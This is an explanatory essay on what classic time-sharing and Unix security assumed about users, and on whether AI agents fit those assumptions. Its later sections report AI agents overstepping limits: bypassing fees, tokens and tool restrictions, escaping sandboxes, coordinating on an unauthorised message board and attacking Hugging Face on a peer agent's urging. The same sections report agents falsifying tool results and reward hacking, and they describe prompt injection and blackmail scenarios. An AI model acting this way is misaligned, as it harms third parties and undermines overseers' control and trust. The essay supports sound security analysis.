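# What Classic Multi-User Operating System Security Assumed About Users, and Whether AI Agents Violate It

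## How a multi-user system keeps its users apart, and where an AI agent runs on it

A multi-user operating system lets several people use one computer at the same time and protects each person's files and running programs from the others. Multics, a project that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began in 1964, was an early and ambitious example. Bell Labs developed Unix a few years later, borrowing many ideas from Multics. Most systems in use today, including Linux and macOS, offer programs much the same services as Unix, and they keep the mechanisms for separating users even on a laptop with a single owner. Many computers with these systems now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action. The people who designed the separation had human users in mind, so their assumptions about humans matter.

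### Why strangers came to share a computer

Around 1960, large computers ran jobs in batches. A programmer handed in a program, an operator ran it in a queue with everyone else's, and the results came back later. Corbató, Daggett and Daley complained in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (1962) that removing a single bug this way usually took several hours, if not a whole day. The only alternative was to debug directly at the machine, which wasted a great deal of expensive computer time.

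Their remedy was time-sharing. Many people type at their own consoles, and a supervisor program runs each person's program in turn for a short burst. If each program gets a turn at least every 0.2 seconds or so, roughly a human reaction time, the machine seems to respond to everyone at once. With *n* people active, each gets on average 1/*n* of the computer's speed. This slowdown matters little during debugging, when most responses need little computation.

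The experimental version at MIT served three people at typewriters plus a background stream of batch jobs, and it already needed most of the hardware protection that later systems rely on. Two programs in memory at the same time could overwrite each other or the supervisor, so the machine had to confine each one to its own region. An input operation started by one user could write data into another user's program, so the hardware had to intercept every such operation and pass it to the supervisor. A clock had to interrupt any program that had used up its turn. These protections were needed even if no user was malicious, because an ordinary bug could cause all of the same problems.

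Keeping users apart mattered more in Multics. *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* (Corbató and Vyssotsky, 1965) argued that an organisation does best to pool its money in the biggest computer it can afford, because computing then costs less and the good software exists mainly for big machines. Corbató and Vyssotsky expected a few hundred simultaneous users, many of them at distant terminals. They considered it more important for these users to share programs and data than to share the processor, so Multics could not isolate users completely. A user had to be able to keep a file private, or let chosen people use it on chosen terms, such as reading it but not changing it. Corbató and Vyssotsky had already learned from experience that privacy is a sensitive matter when terminals are "anonymously remote".

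Unix used the same arrangement on much cheaper machines. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) described a system that could run on $40,000 of hardware, and by the paper's 1978 revision more than 600 installations had adopted it.

### One request to open a file

Suppose Ana has an account on a Unix machine and types a command to display her file `/home/ana/notes`. The command starts a process, which is a running program together with its own memory. The textbook *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), which is built around a small teaching version of Unix, explains that the processor confines this process by running it in user mode, where it can't execute instructions that control the hardware or change which memory it can reach. Those instructions work only in supervisor mode, where the kernel runs. The kernel is the part of the operating system that has full hardware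 privilege and checks every request from ordinary programs.

Ana's program cannot access the disk directly, so it makes a system call, a request for one of a fixed list of kernel services. Here the call is `open`, and the program passes it the file's name and a flag for reading or writing. A special instruction switches the processor into supervisor mode and, in the same step, jumps to an entry point that the kernel has set in advance. If a malicious program could choose its own entry point, it could skip the check.

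The kernel first checks the arguments, for instance whether the memory address given for the file's name lies inside the program's own memory. Then it looks for the file, following the steps described in the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*. The search starts at the top directory and goes down through `home` and `ana`, and the process needs permission to search each directory on the way. When the kernel reaches the file, it compares the process's user ID, the number by which Unix records which account the process runs for, with the user ID of the file's owner. If the two match, the owner's permission bits apply. Otherwise, the kernel applies the group permissions if the process belongs to the file's group, and the permissions for everyone else if it does not.

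Ana's number matches and her permissions allow reading, so the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that her program passes in later calls to read the file. If another user, Ben, runs the same command and Ana has kept the file private, the kernel returns a "Permission denied" error instead of a descriptor.

The decision depended on the process's IDs, the permissions along the path and the kind of access requested. The call doesn't record what the file is for, or whether Ana knows that one of her programs requested it.

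### Accounts, root and the trusted computing base

When Ana logs in, the system starts a shell under her user ID. A shell is an ordinary program that reads typed commands and runs them. Each command runs as a child process of the shell, and according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, which it passes on to its own children. Apart from some specially marked programs, everything Ana starts, directly or through other programs, therefore carries her user ID.

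Besides using the user ID to control access to files, the kernel checks it when one process tries to send a signal to another (to stop it, for example), when a process asks for a higher scheduling priority, and when it checks resource limits. The system also uses groups, which are numbered sets of accounts. A group is useful for a team that shares files, and one process can belong to many groups at once.

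User ID 0 belongs to root, also called the super-user. On a traditional Unix system, a process with that ID bypasses every restriction on access to files. Ritchie and Thompson gave the example of a program that dumps and reloads the whole file system, which file protections would otherwise obstruct. Linux has since divided root's power into privileges that an administrator can grant separately, but a process that holds all of them is as powerful as a traditional root process.

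In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard name, the principal, to the person or entity that a user ID is supposed to represent. They defined the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and thus "the unit of accountability". A program acts on behalf of its principal, and its actions are attributed to that principal. They considered "user" a less precise word, which people use for the individual who is accountable for some set of activities. On a machine like Ana's, the user and the principal are usually the same. Ana is both, and her user ID represents her in every check.

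All of this depends on the trusted computing base. An early definition by MITRE, a research contractor to the US government, described it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The term now usually covers all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. That means the processor and the kernel, and in practice also the programs that run as root, since a mistake in one of those programs can undo the kernel's checks.

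MIT's *OS design* (2025), a set of lecture notes for an operating systems course, states that designers assume user code is actively malicious and kernel code is trustworthy. They also know that kernels contain bugs, any of which may give an attacker a way in. Most Unix kernels, including Linux, are single large programs, and Cox and colleagues remark that such kernels tend to grow until no one developer understands all the interactions between their parts.

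### An agent as one of its owner's processes

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces more text. The tools are ordinary programs that write a file, search the web, send an email or run a shell command. The agent runtime is conventional software that connects the model to the tools. It runs the loop, passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls that the model returns.

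One of their examples is a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime combines the request with its standing instructions, any notes it has kept about the owner (such as where she lives) and descriptions of the available tools, then passes this text to the model. The model outputs the name of a tool, here a weather service, and the arguments for it. The runtime parses that output, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The text now contains the forecast, so the next output can be a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

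Agents of this kind have spread quickly. Coding agents such as Claude Code use the file system and shell to develop software. OpenClaw, a general-purpose runtime released in November 2025, also handles email, calendars and web accounts. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. It can start work when a message arrives or at a scheduled time, even if its owner is away from the keyboard.

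The model often runs in a remote data centre, while the runtime runs on the owner's machine as an ordinary process. If Ana starts the runtime from her shell, it inherits her user ID, and so does every command it launches. When the model's output calls for `/home/ana/notes`, the runtime makes the same `open` call as the display command did, and the kernel compares the same two numbers and returns a descriptor. The permission check does not distinguish this from Ana reading her own notes. The runtime then adds the file's contents to the text for the next round, which means they leave the machine if the model is remote.

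An owner can instead give the agent a separate account or run it in a sandbox, which gives a program a restricted view of the machine. NemoClaw, a wrapper from the chip company Nvidia, starts the whole agent inside a sandbox. Without a step like these, the system places the same restrictions on the agent as on Ana, so the agent can't read Ben's private files but can read hers.

Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as its kernel. This seems a sensible design, but many current runtimes fall well short of it. In many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, tools and file access share a single zone of trust, and some rules exist only as sentences in the model's instructions. The processor's two modes back up a real kernel, but a runtime that checks its own tool calls has no such support unless somebody builds it in.

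Prompt injection shows the weakness of rules written as sentences most clearly. It happens when the model treats text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. This is possible because the runtime gives the model tool results in the same body of text as the owner's request. Pirch and colleagues think that making models resistant to this kind of manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future.

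### Wrong code and wrong beliefs

A protection can fail because of a mistake in the code. One missing check in the kernel could let Ben read Ana's notes, whatever permissions she had set. Such flaws have existed since the field began. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in all the penetration exercises run on a large number of general-purpose systems, users could write programs to obtain information they had no right to. Even systems built with security as an important objective had these flaws.

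A protection can also fail when all its code is correct, because its designers were wrong about who would try to get past it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of four-letter passwords, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. Someone who types each guess at a terminal, at five seconds a guess, needs 26 days without sleep to try them all, so four letters might be enough against that person. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, even though the code that compares the passwords works correctly in both cases.

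Agents bear on both kinds of failure, mistakes in code and false beliefs about users. An agent's runtime is new software with flaws of its own. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within about half a year of its release, 46 of them rated critical or high. A model that is good at programming can also search older code, including the kernel, for mistakes as long as somebody pays for the computing. The designers of time-sharing systems also relied on at least six assumptions about users, from how fast they work to whether anyone can hold them to account, and an agent may not fit any of them. For each protection, the question is therefore whether an agent can exploit a flaw in the code, violates an assumption behind the protection, or faces a limit that holds for any user.

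## What the designers of time-sharing systems wrote about their users

The original texts only partly support the common claim that the designers of time-sharing systems expected friendly users. By 1970 a US government task force was describing users who might search an operating system for loopholes, and in 1972 an Air Force panel planned a research programme around the malicious user. The claim fits early Unix better, because its developers worked among colleagues they trusted, but they knew that the system had many security holes.

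### Hostile users in the military reports

The armed forces wanted one computer to hold secret and unclassified work at the same time, for people with different clearances. (A clearance is the government's permission, after an investigation, to see information up to a given level of secrecy.) The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, examined whether this was possible. The task force thought existing technology could make a system acceptably secure, even against subversion from inside, in a "closed environment", where every user has a clearance and works at a guarded console over protected lines. It concluded that no existing technology could secure a system in an "open environment", where some users have no clearance and connect over ordinary lines.

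Most of the dangers the task force describes involve hostile users, such as a legitimate user who understands the access controls and manipulates them to reach other people's files, or an enemy agent employed by the organisation. The task force also describes trap doors, which are hidden entry points that bypass the controls. It wanted systems to ration their capacity so that an intruder could capture no more than a fixed share.

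James Anderson, who sat on the task force's technical panel with Jerome Saltzer of MIT, went further two years later in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). He reported for an Air Force panel that the designers of commercial systems "never considered other than a benign environment". They attributed any apparent violation to accident and dismissed a deliberate attempt to take over the machine as unrealistic for business customers. The claim that designers assumed friendly users therefore dates back to at least 1972, when it was a complaint about commercial products.

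Until then, military installations had kept outsiders away with guards, locks and encrypted lines. They dealt with insiders by clearing every user for the most secret information on the machine, which, as Anderson put it, eliminated the internal threat "by definition". This was expensive because installations bought separate computers for separate work or ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected. The panel estimated the extra cost to the Air Force at about $100 million a year. The military had therefore paid for background checks rather than assuming that its users would cooperate.

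Anderson tied the danger to how much programming a user can do. Someone who can only send fixed queries to a database has few tools for an attack, but someone who can write and run any program can try to subvert the operating system itself. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against what its user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

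- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how protection failed in GCOS III, the operating system of a commercial Honeywell machine. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, even when it was doing work for a user. All of GCOS III therefore had to count as part of the protection, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

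The panel also estimated what an attack would cost. A person who knew the system could find and exploit a flaw in the version the manufacturer supplied with a month's work or less and under $1,000 of computer time, for a total of less than $3,000 (somewhat over $20,000 in today's money). Repairing every known flaw would raise the cost to only $8,000, for three months' labour at $2,000 a month and $2,000 of computer time. Rewriting selected parts of the system would raise it to $100,000 or more. Only a complete redesign, at upwards of $10 million for each type of system, would block the attacker.

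One case suggests that even these figures understated the attackers' advantage. After a successful penetration exercise, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second exercise succeeded in less than one person-week. Anderson added that no known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had ever failed. He also warned against relying on such teams, because if one did fail, nobody would know whether the system was secure.

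Roger Schell, the Air Force major who managed Anderson's study, later attacked Multics with Paul Karger, and they published their findings in 1974 as *Multics Security Evaluation*. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recalled finding significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. They considered the individual flaws much less important than their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection from within. Such software includes Trojan horses, which appear useful but have a hidden purpose, and trap doors.

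The Multics designers knew that their system was imperfect. In *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues an updated list of verified problems that MIT had not yet fixed on its own machine. Saltzer's 1974 paper on how Multics controls sharing ends by describing several known weaknesses in the system. Later hardware took over important checks from software, and according to Multicians, a website about the system's history, nobody ever discovered a back door in the version that ran on that hardware.

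### Unix among colleagues

In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) began by admitting that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". He wrote that this alone guaranteed a vast number of holes, and that the same was true of most systems.

Ritchie thought Unix was weakest against overuse. It had no limit on how much disk space a user could take or how many files they could create, so one faulty program could fill the disk and stop everybody's work. The version at the time capped the number of processes per user, but twenty or so demanding jobs still left little for anyone else. Ritchie called the system "essentially defenseless" against this kind of abuse and saw no easy fix.

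Ritchie could tolerate the weakness because of where he worked. When something went wrong there, it was fairly easy to see what had happened, "to identify the user responsible, and take appropriate action". He wrote that such trouble was rare in practice because "we have not been faced with malicious users" and because there was plenty of spare capacity to absorb accidents. He was describing one community, and never wrote that users elsewhere would behave as well.

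Sharing among colleagues also influenced the default file permissions. Unix commands had traditionally created files that everyone on the machine could read and change. By the time of the paper, each user could choose a stricter default, and the standard setting at login let people outside the owner's group read new files but not change them.

Ritchie was more confident about protecting files from snooping and destruction. He judged the mechanism "(almost) adequate theoretically" and thought the trouble was how much care people needed when using it. He considered the mere existence of a super-user a blemish on any protection scheme. He also wrote that Unix had "the necessary characteristics to make security serviceable", a remark that opens *Security and UNIX*, a section of Practical UNIX & Internet Security. Both judgements seem fair, since Unix had a workable mechanism for separating users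 and its early community used it loosely. Lettieri (2023), in *Notes on “On the Security of UNIX” by D. M. Ritchie*, found most of the paper still true in some form.

The same tolerance existed elsewhere. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, Schafer recalled writing a small program with a couple of colleagues that took over a time-sharing system to make room for their own work. It sometimes crashed the machine, which angered the other users and the staff, but people put it down to "college kids having fun" and did not regard the group as malicious. That judgment depended on knowing who was responsible, since a stranger's program that did the same things would have looked like an attack.

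By the 1980s many Unix users no longer knew each other. In 1984 Fred Grampp and Robert Morris of Bell Labs published an article on the system's hazards, which Bell Labs lists in a later printing as *UNIX System Security* (1987). Morris had earlier worked with Ken Thompson to make Unix passwords harder to guess. In the article's abstract, Grampp and Morris hoped that "an educated community of users" would lead to stronger protection. They thought a sensible balance between security and ease of use was far more important than strength alone. Their remedy still depended on people learning the hazards and changing their habits.

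### Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial is closer in spirit to the military reports. They wrote that the biggest complication is that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system". They therefore did not count a feature as protection if it prevents accidents but a user can bypass it on purpose.

Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, four of them revised from Saltzer's paper on Multics:

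- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. In normal use nobody tries the improper routes to a file, so nobody notices a mistake that leaves one open. People have to find such mistakes by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if there isn't much of it.
- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access and list what is permitted. A mistake then tends to show up as a refusal, which users quickly notice. If the system instead lists who is excluded, a mistake tends to let someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.
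- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A system that saves time by remembering an earlier decision has to update it when permissions change.
- Open design: do not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Depend on passwords or keys, which are easier to protect, and let outsiders examine everything else.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys and make different people or programs responsible for them. One accident, deception or breach of trust is then not enough.
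- Least privilege: let every program and every user operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Every shared part is a potential path for information between them. If a function could go either in the supervisor or in a library that each user runs separately, it belongs in the library.
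- Psychological acceptability: make the interface so easy that people apply the protections correctly as a matter of routine. It should match their own picture of what they want to protect, because they will make errors if they have to translate that picture into a very different language.

Most of this advice does not require users to be friendly. Least privilege is useful whether a program is malicious, faulty or misled, and separation of privilege explicitly covers deception. But psychological acceptability depends on a person who knows what they want to protect and can express it. The early Unix practice of making new files writable by everyone goes against fail-safe defaults, and the super-user is hard to reconcile with least privilege.

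Saltzer and Schroeder did not expect a computer to enforce everything. They thought that in some applications, a code of ethics or people's lack of knowledge about computers protects information well enough. They also listed "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" among the mechanisms outside the computer that could provide some of the protection.

### Two principles they accepted only with reservations

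Analysts of physical security had suggested two more principles, work factor and compromise recording. Saltzer and Schroeder thought both applied "only imperfectly" to computers.

Work factor is the effort needed to defeat a protection, compared with the resources an attacker has. It is easy to calculate for a password, because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible passwords by 26.

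File permissions have nothing comparable to count. If the kernel correctly compares Ben's user ID with Ana's, it will refuse his request for her notes however many times he makes it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that defeating many computer protections by systematic attack "may be logically impossible". An attacker has to use an indirect strategy, such as waiting for an accidental hardware failure or searching for an implementation error. The effort required then depends on the length of that wait or search, which they thought very difficult to estimate reliably.

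Anderson's panel had made estimates of this kind, based on past penetration exercises. It allowed three months or less for finding a new flaw in a repaired system, and the exercise against a real repaired system took under a week. The estimate therefore held as an upper limit but was little help in predicting how long a particular search would take. If the effort needed to find a flaw can't be calculated, nobody can show that it is great enough to deter an attacker.

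Compromise recording means accepting that someone may get in and making sure the owner finds out. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can reach the papers but can't avoid damaging the cabinet. A computer can imitate this by recording when each file was last used and reporting the date to the file's owner. They doubted this was dependable, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo any other damage and erase the records of tampering.

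According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, most analysts and developers now accept both principles despite these doubts, and advice on choosing complex passwords rests on a work factor calculation. But that example concerns a secret with a known number of possibilities, so it does not answer the objection about flaws.

### Grades for different threats

The military later turned the difference between friendly and hostile users into a scale. According to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, the armed forces realised in the 1970s that no computer system met their requirements for classified documents. Research under Schell then produced explicit models of the government's rules. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover.

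Systems that met none of the higher standards got a D. The lowest passing grade, C1, was for an environment of "cooperating users processing data at the same level(s) of sensitivity". It required discretionary access control, which lets a file's owner set and change its access rules at will. C2 added individual accountability, with a login for each person and a record of security-related events. B1 and above also required mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and their programs cannot relax.

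The higher grades mostly required better evidence that the protection worked. A B2 system needed a formal model of its policy and had to be "relatively resistant to penetration". Multics received this grade in 1985. B3 required a protection mechanism small enough to analyse and test, which was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. A1 required the same functions as B3, plus formal verification of the design.

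Guidance from 1985 told buyers how to choose. They assigned a number to the most sensitive data on the machine and another to the clearance of its least trusted user, then subtracted:

risk index = highest data sensitivity − lowest user clearance

Secret data was rated 3 and a Confidential clearance 2. A machine that held Secret data and served someone cleared only for Confidential therefore had a risk index of 1, the difference between the two ratings, and needed a grade of at least B1. Larger differences required higher grades. The designers of this scheme treated users' cooperation as a property of each installation, which the buyer had to assess before choosing a system. They relied on background investigations to measure it.

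### Six assumptions, and how firmly the authors held them

What these designers wrote and built implies six assumptions about users, though none of them drew up a list. For each assumption, the table gives a passage or design choice that reflects it and a mechanism that depends on it.

| Assumption | Text or design choice | Mechanism that depends on it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs do what their user wants | Ritchie: the kernel decides by comparing the process's user ID with the file's | File permissions | Implied by practice; Karger and Schell showed that it can fail |
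| Most users cooperate | Ritchie: no malicious users so far | Shared disk space without limits; open default permissions | Stated as experience at one site; Anderson rejected it |
| Users act at human pace | Saltzer and Schroeder: four letters may do if the attacker types each guess | Short passwords; clean-up by hand after overuse | Implied by practice; doubted in the same passage |
| Flaws are costly to find and use | Saltzer: a working system with known holes still unfixed | A large kernel that all users share | Implied by practice; doubted by Anderson and by Saltzer and Schroeder |
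| Users are answerable persons | Saltzer and Schroeder: a user is the individual accountable for some activities | Accounts and logs | Stated |
| Whoever grants access understands the grant | Saltzer and Schroeder: protections should match the user's mental image | Discretionary access control | Stated as a design goal; the authors expected errors where it is not met |

The permission check contains an easily missed assumption that a program carries out its user's wishes. Anderson wanted the system to limit each program to what an authority had approved for "the user on whose behalf the program is executed". This rule determines whose permissions apply but doesn't establish that the program is doing what that user wants, so a Trojan horse passes the check with its victim's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of the problem, and their glossary includes confinement, which means letting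 a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release them.

Human pace gets the least discussion of the six. Besides the example of typed passwords, it appears in Ritchie's approach to overuse, in which someone notices the damage, works out who caused it and speaks to that person. This works if incidents are rare and each culprit does damage slowly enough for an administrator to keep up.

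The evidence about flaws is mixed. Anderson thought a flaw could be bought for a few thousand dollars, which would hardly stop a foreign government. Yet the people who ran the machines kept them in service with flaws they knew about. They may have judged that few users had the skill and the months of free time to look for a flaw, or that the work could not wait, but the texts do not show which. Either way, their systems were safer if an attack required rare expertise.

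The assumption that users could be held answerable for their conduct has the broadest support. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman described an early military system whose designers left the conduct of personnel to extensive existing rules that had a basis in law. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards advised that many sites could rely mostly on physical, procedural and administrative controls, and would then not need to trust the software's internal controls. All of these measures require the user to be a person, because a contract deters someone who can lose a job or be sued, and a clearance reflects an investigation into someone's life.

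The idea that users understood the access they granted was more a hope than a finding. Ritchie thought the main weakness of Unix file protection was the care it demanded from users, and Grampp and Morris wanted to educate them. All three treated misunderstanding as something a competent person could correct, given a reasonable interface and some instruction.

In the military reports, even the hostile user was a person. Anderson estimated the cost of attacks in months of an analyst's salary. He expected that partly rewriting a system would, among other benefits, raise the risk of detection, which matters only to an attacker with something to lose. His reference monitor also depended on positive identification of every user at all times. With that identification, a monitor without flaws would refuse forbidden requests no matter how fast they came or how much the attacker could spend. It would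 still allow harmful requests that the user's permissions cover, and most real systems have no monitor that anyone has fully checked.

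## Whether AI agents behave as cooperative users

A system with generous permissions and unfixed holes can run for years if most of its users cooperate. AI agents also cooperate most of the time, but in several cases from 2026 agents broke rules to finish a task. In the worst of these, about 700 agents joined an attack on another company. People who design protections for agents consider that an agent may make mistakes, that someone may mislead it, or that it may work against the rules to reach a goal.

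### Three descriptions of an agent as a user

The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* describes agents as "sub-users" of their owner's computer, comparable to employees with limited accounts on a company's machines. The typical danger in this view is a mistake, and the essay's examples include a Google agent that accidentally wiped a user's entire disk. Agents usually inherit their owner's full access, which people rarely give even to someone they trust.

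The proposed remedy is to give the agent its own account and list everything it may do. The essay's case is that existing Unix and Linux controls are enough for this:

- File permissions keep the agent in its own home directory unless the owner grants more.
- The agent gets no administrative privileges, only the particular commands it needs.
- Its network traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that allows only listed destinations.
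- Limits on processor time, memory, disk and bandwidth stop it from starving other users.

A misled agent is a different problem, because its owner may have good reasons for granting the access that an attacker then exploits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a prompt injection led Claude Code to leak secrets from a developer's machine. Running the agent under a separate account would have helped only if it could have done its work without reading those secrets.

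Like Pirch and colleagues, the researchers would treat the model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it. They want to separate instructions from data, limit permissions to the current task, and use information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. All three protections still have unsolved problems. The researchers suspect that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that relies on the model itself. Nobody can yet translate an owner's request in ordinary language into precise permissions that are guaranteed to match it. Information flow control is hard because a model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that each output may contain information from every input.

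These two proposals are more similar than they sound, because a Unix kernel treats an agent with its own account as one more untrusted user. They disagree about how much the enforcing software has to withstand. The sub-user essay assumes that Unix controls will hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the model as a potential attacker of the controls themselves, and argues that the rules should hold whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective.

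Most of the evidence of agents breaking rules comes from the companies that train the models. Some of it concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score in a way its developers did not intend. The agent pursues a goal it was given, but by forbidden means. Researchers at Anthropic use another term, agentic misalignment, for a model that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example to protect another model. Anthropic's earlier work on this used invented scenarios, including some in which models resorted to blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. The incidents on real systems look more like reward hacking.

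An agent of this kind calls for independent protections, since it may look for a way around each obstacle it meets. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advises organisations to assume that models may find new flaws and attack the controls themselves, and to combine independent measures for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. OpenAI still considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as vital as ever.

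### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four groups of much less dramatic cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that its owner had put behind a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

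Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The form could have been a mistake. Getting past a fee or a token is harder to explain as a mistake, because the purpose of such a barrier is usually plain. Anthropic withheld many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, so outsiders can't judge how clear each restriction was. The cases still suggest that an agent can treat a barrier as one more difficulty in the task, even when the task is ordinary. Many of the restrictions that people rely on at work are similarly easy to get past, and are effective mainly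 because most people respect them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. The tasks required agents to hack, but only an assigned target. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

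OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out several protections that its customers' agents have. These included classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, system prompts (standing instructions) that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI sells a version of one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things.

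On July 8, agents reached the public internet through a flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service as a message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained root on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

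Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. When it announced the intrusion on July 16, it still did not know which model was responsible.

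OpenAI itself was alerted to unusual activity inside its research network on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. Agents also exploited a kernel flaw there that day. Staff connected the activity with Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, during training. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. It removed their access, repaired the service and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

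Ritchie relied on roughly this procedure at Bell Labs, where it worked because the culprit was a colleague who would presumably behave better afterwards. At OpenAI, after staff removed one route, new runs of the models found another.

### Why the agents took part

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The company also blames itself for not extending its strongest safeguards to all internal tests.

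The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that related behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In some cases the model had received rewards after probing systems outside its task, so training had probably reinforced the behaviour.

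METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers the week from July 7. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they also gave reasons for joining, mainly that the results would be useful to everyone and that they should help their peers.

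Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. OpenAI's first announcement (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the right flag by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

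METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training and couldn't run the research model themselves. But they reached their own conclusions from unredacted transcripts, and those conclusions agree with OpenAI's on the main facts.

The agents in the transcripts are also difficult to sort into the misled and the disobedient. One agent wrote that its instructions were to attack the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it. The first agent therefore broke a rule it had just written down because a peer had misled it.

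OpenAI quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and left, and others that argued against particular tactics. Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. However, about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified tool results. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, and the agents' reasoning about it concerned the automatic scorer and never human reviewers, but a system administrator would still have reason to worry about a user who falsifies records.

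### How cheating spreads between agents

A single incident can't show how much the agents influenced one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told to stop and explain why if a task was impossible, and not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it did either to make the faulty test pass.

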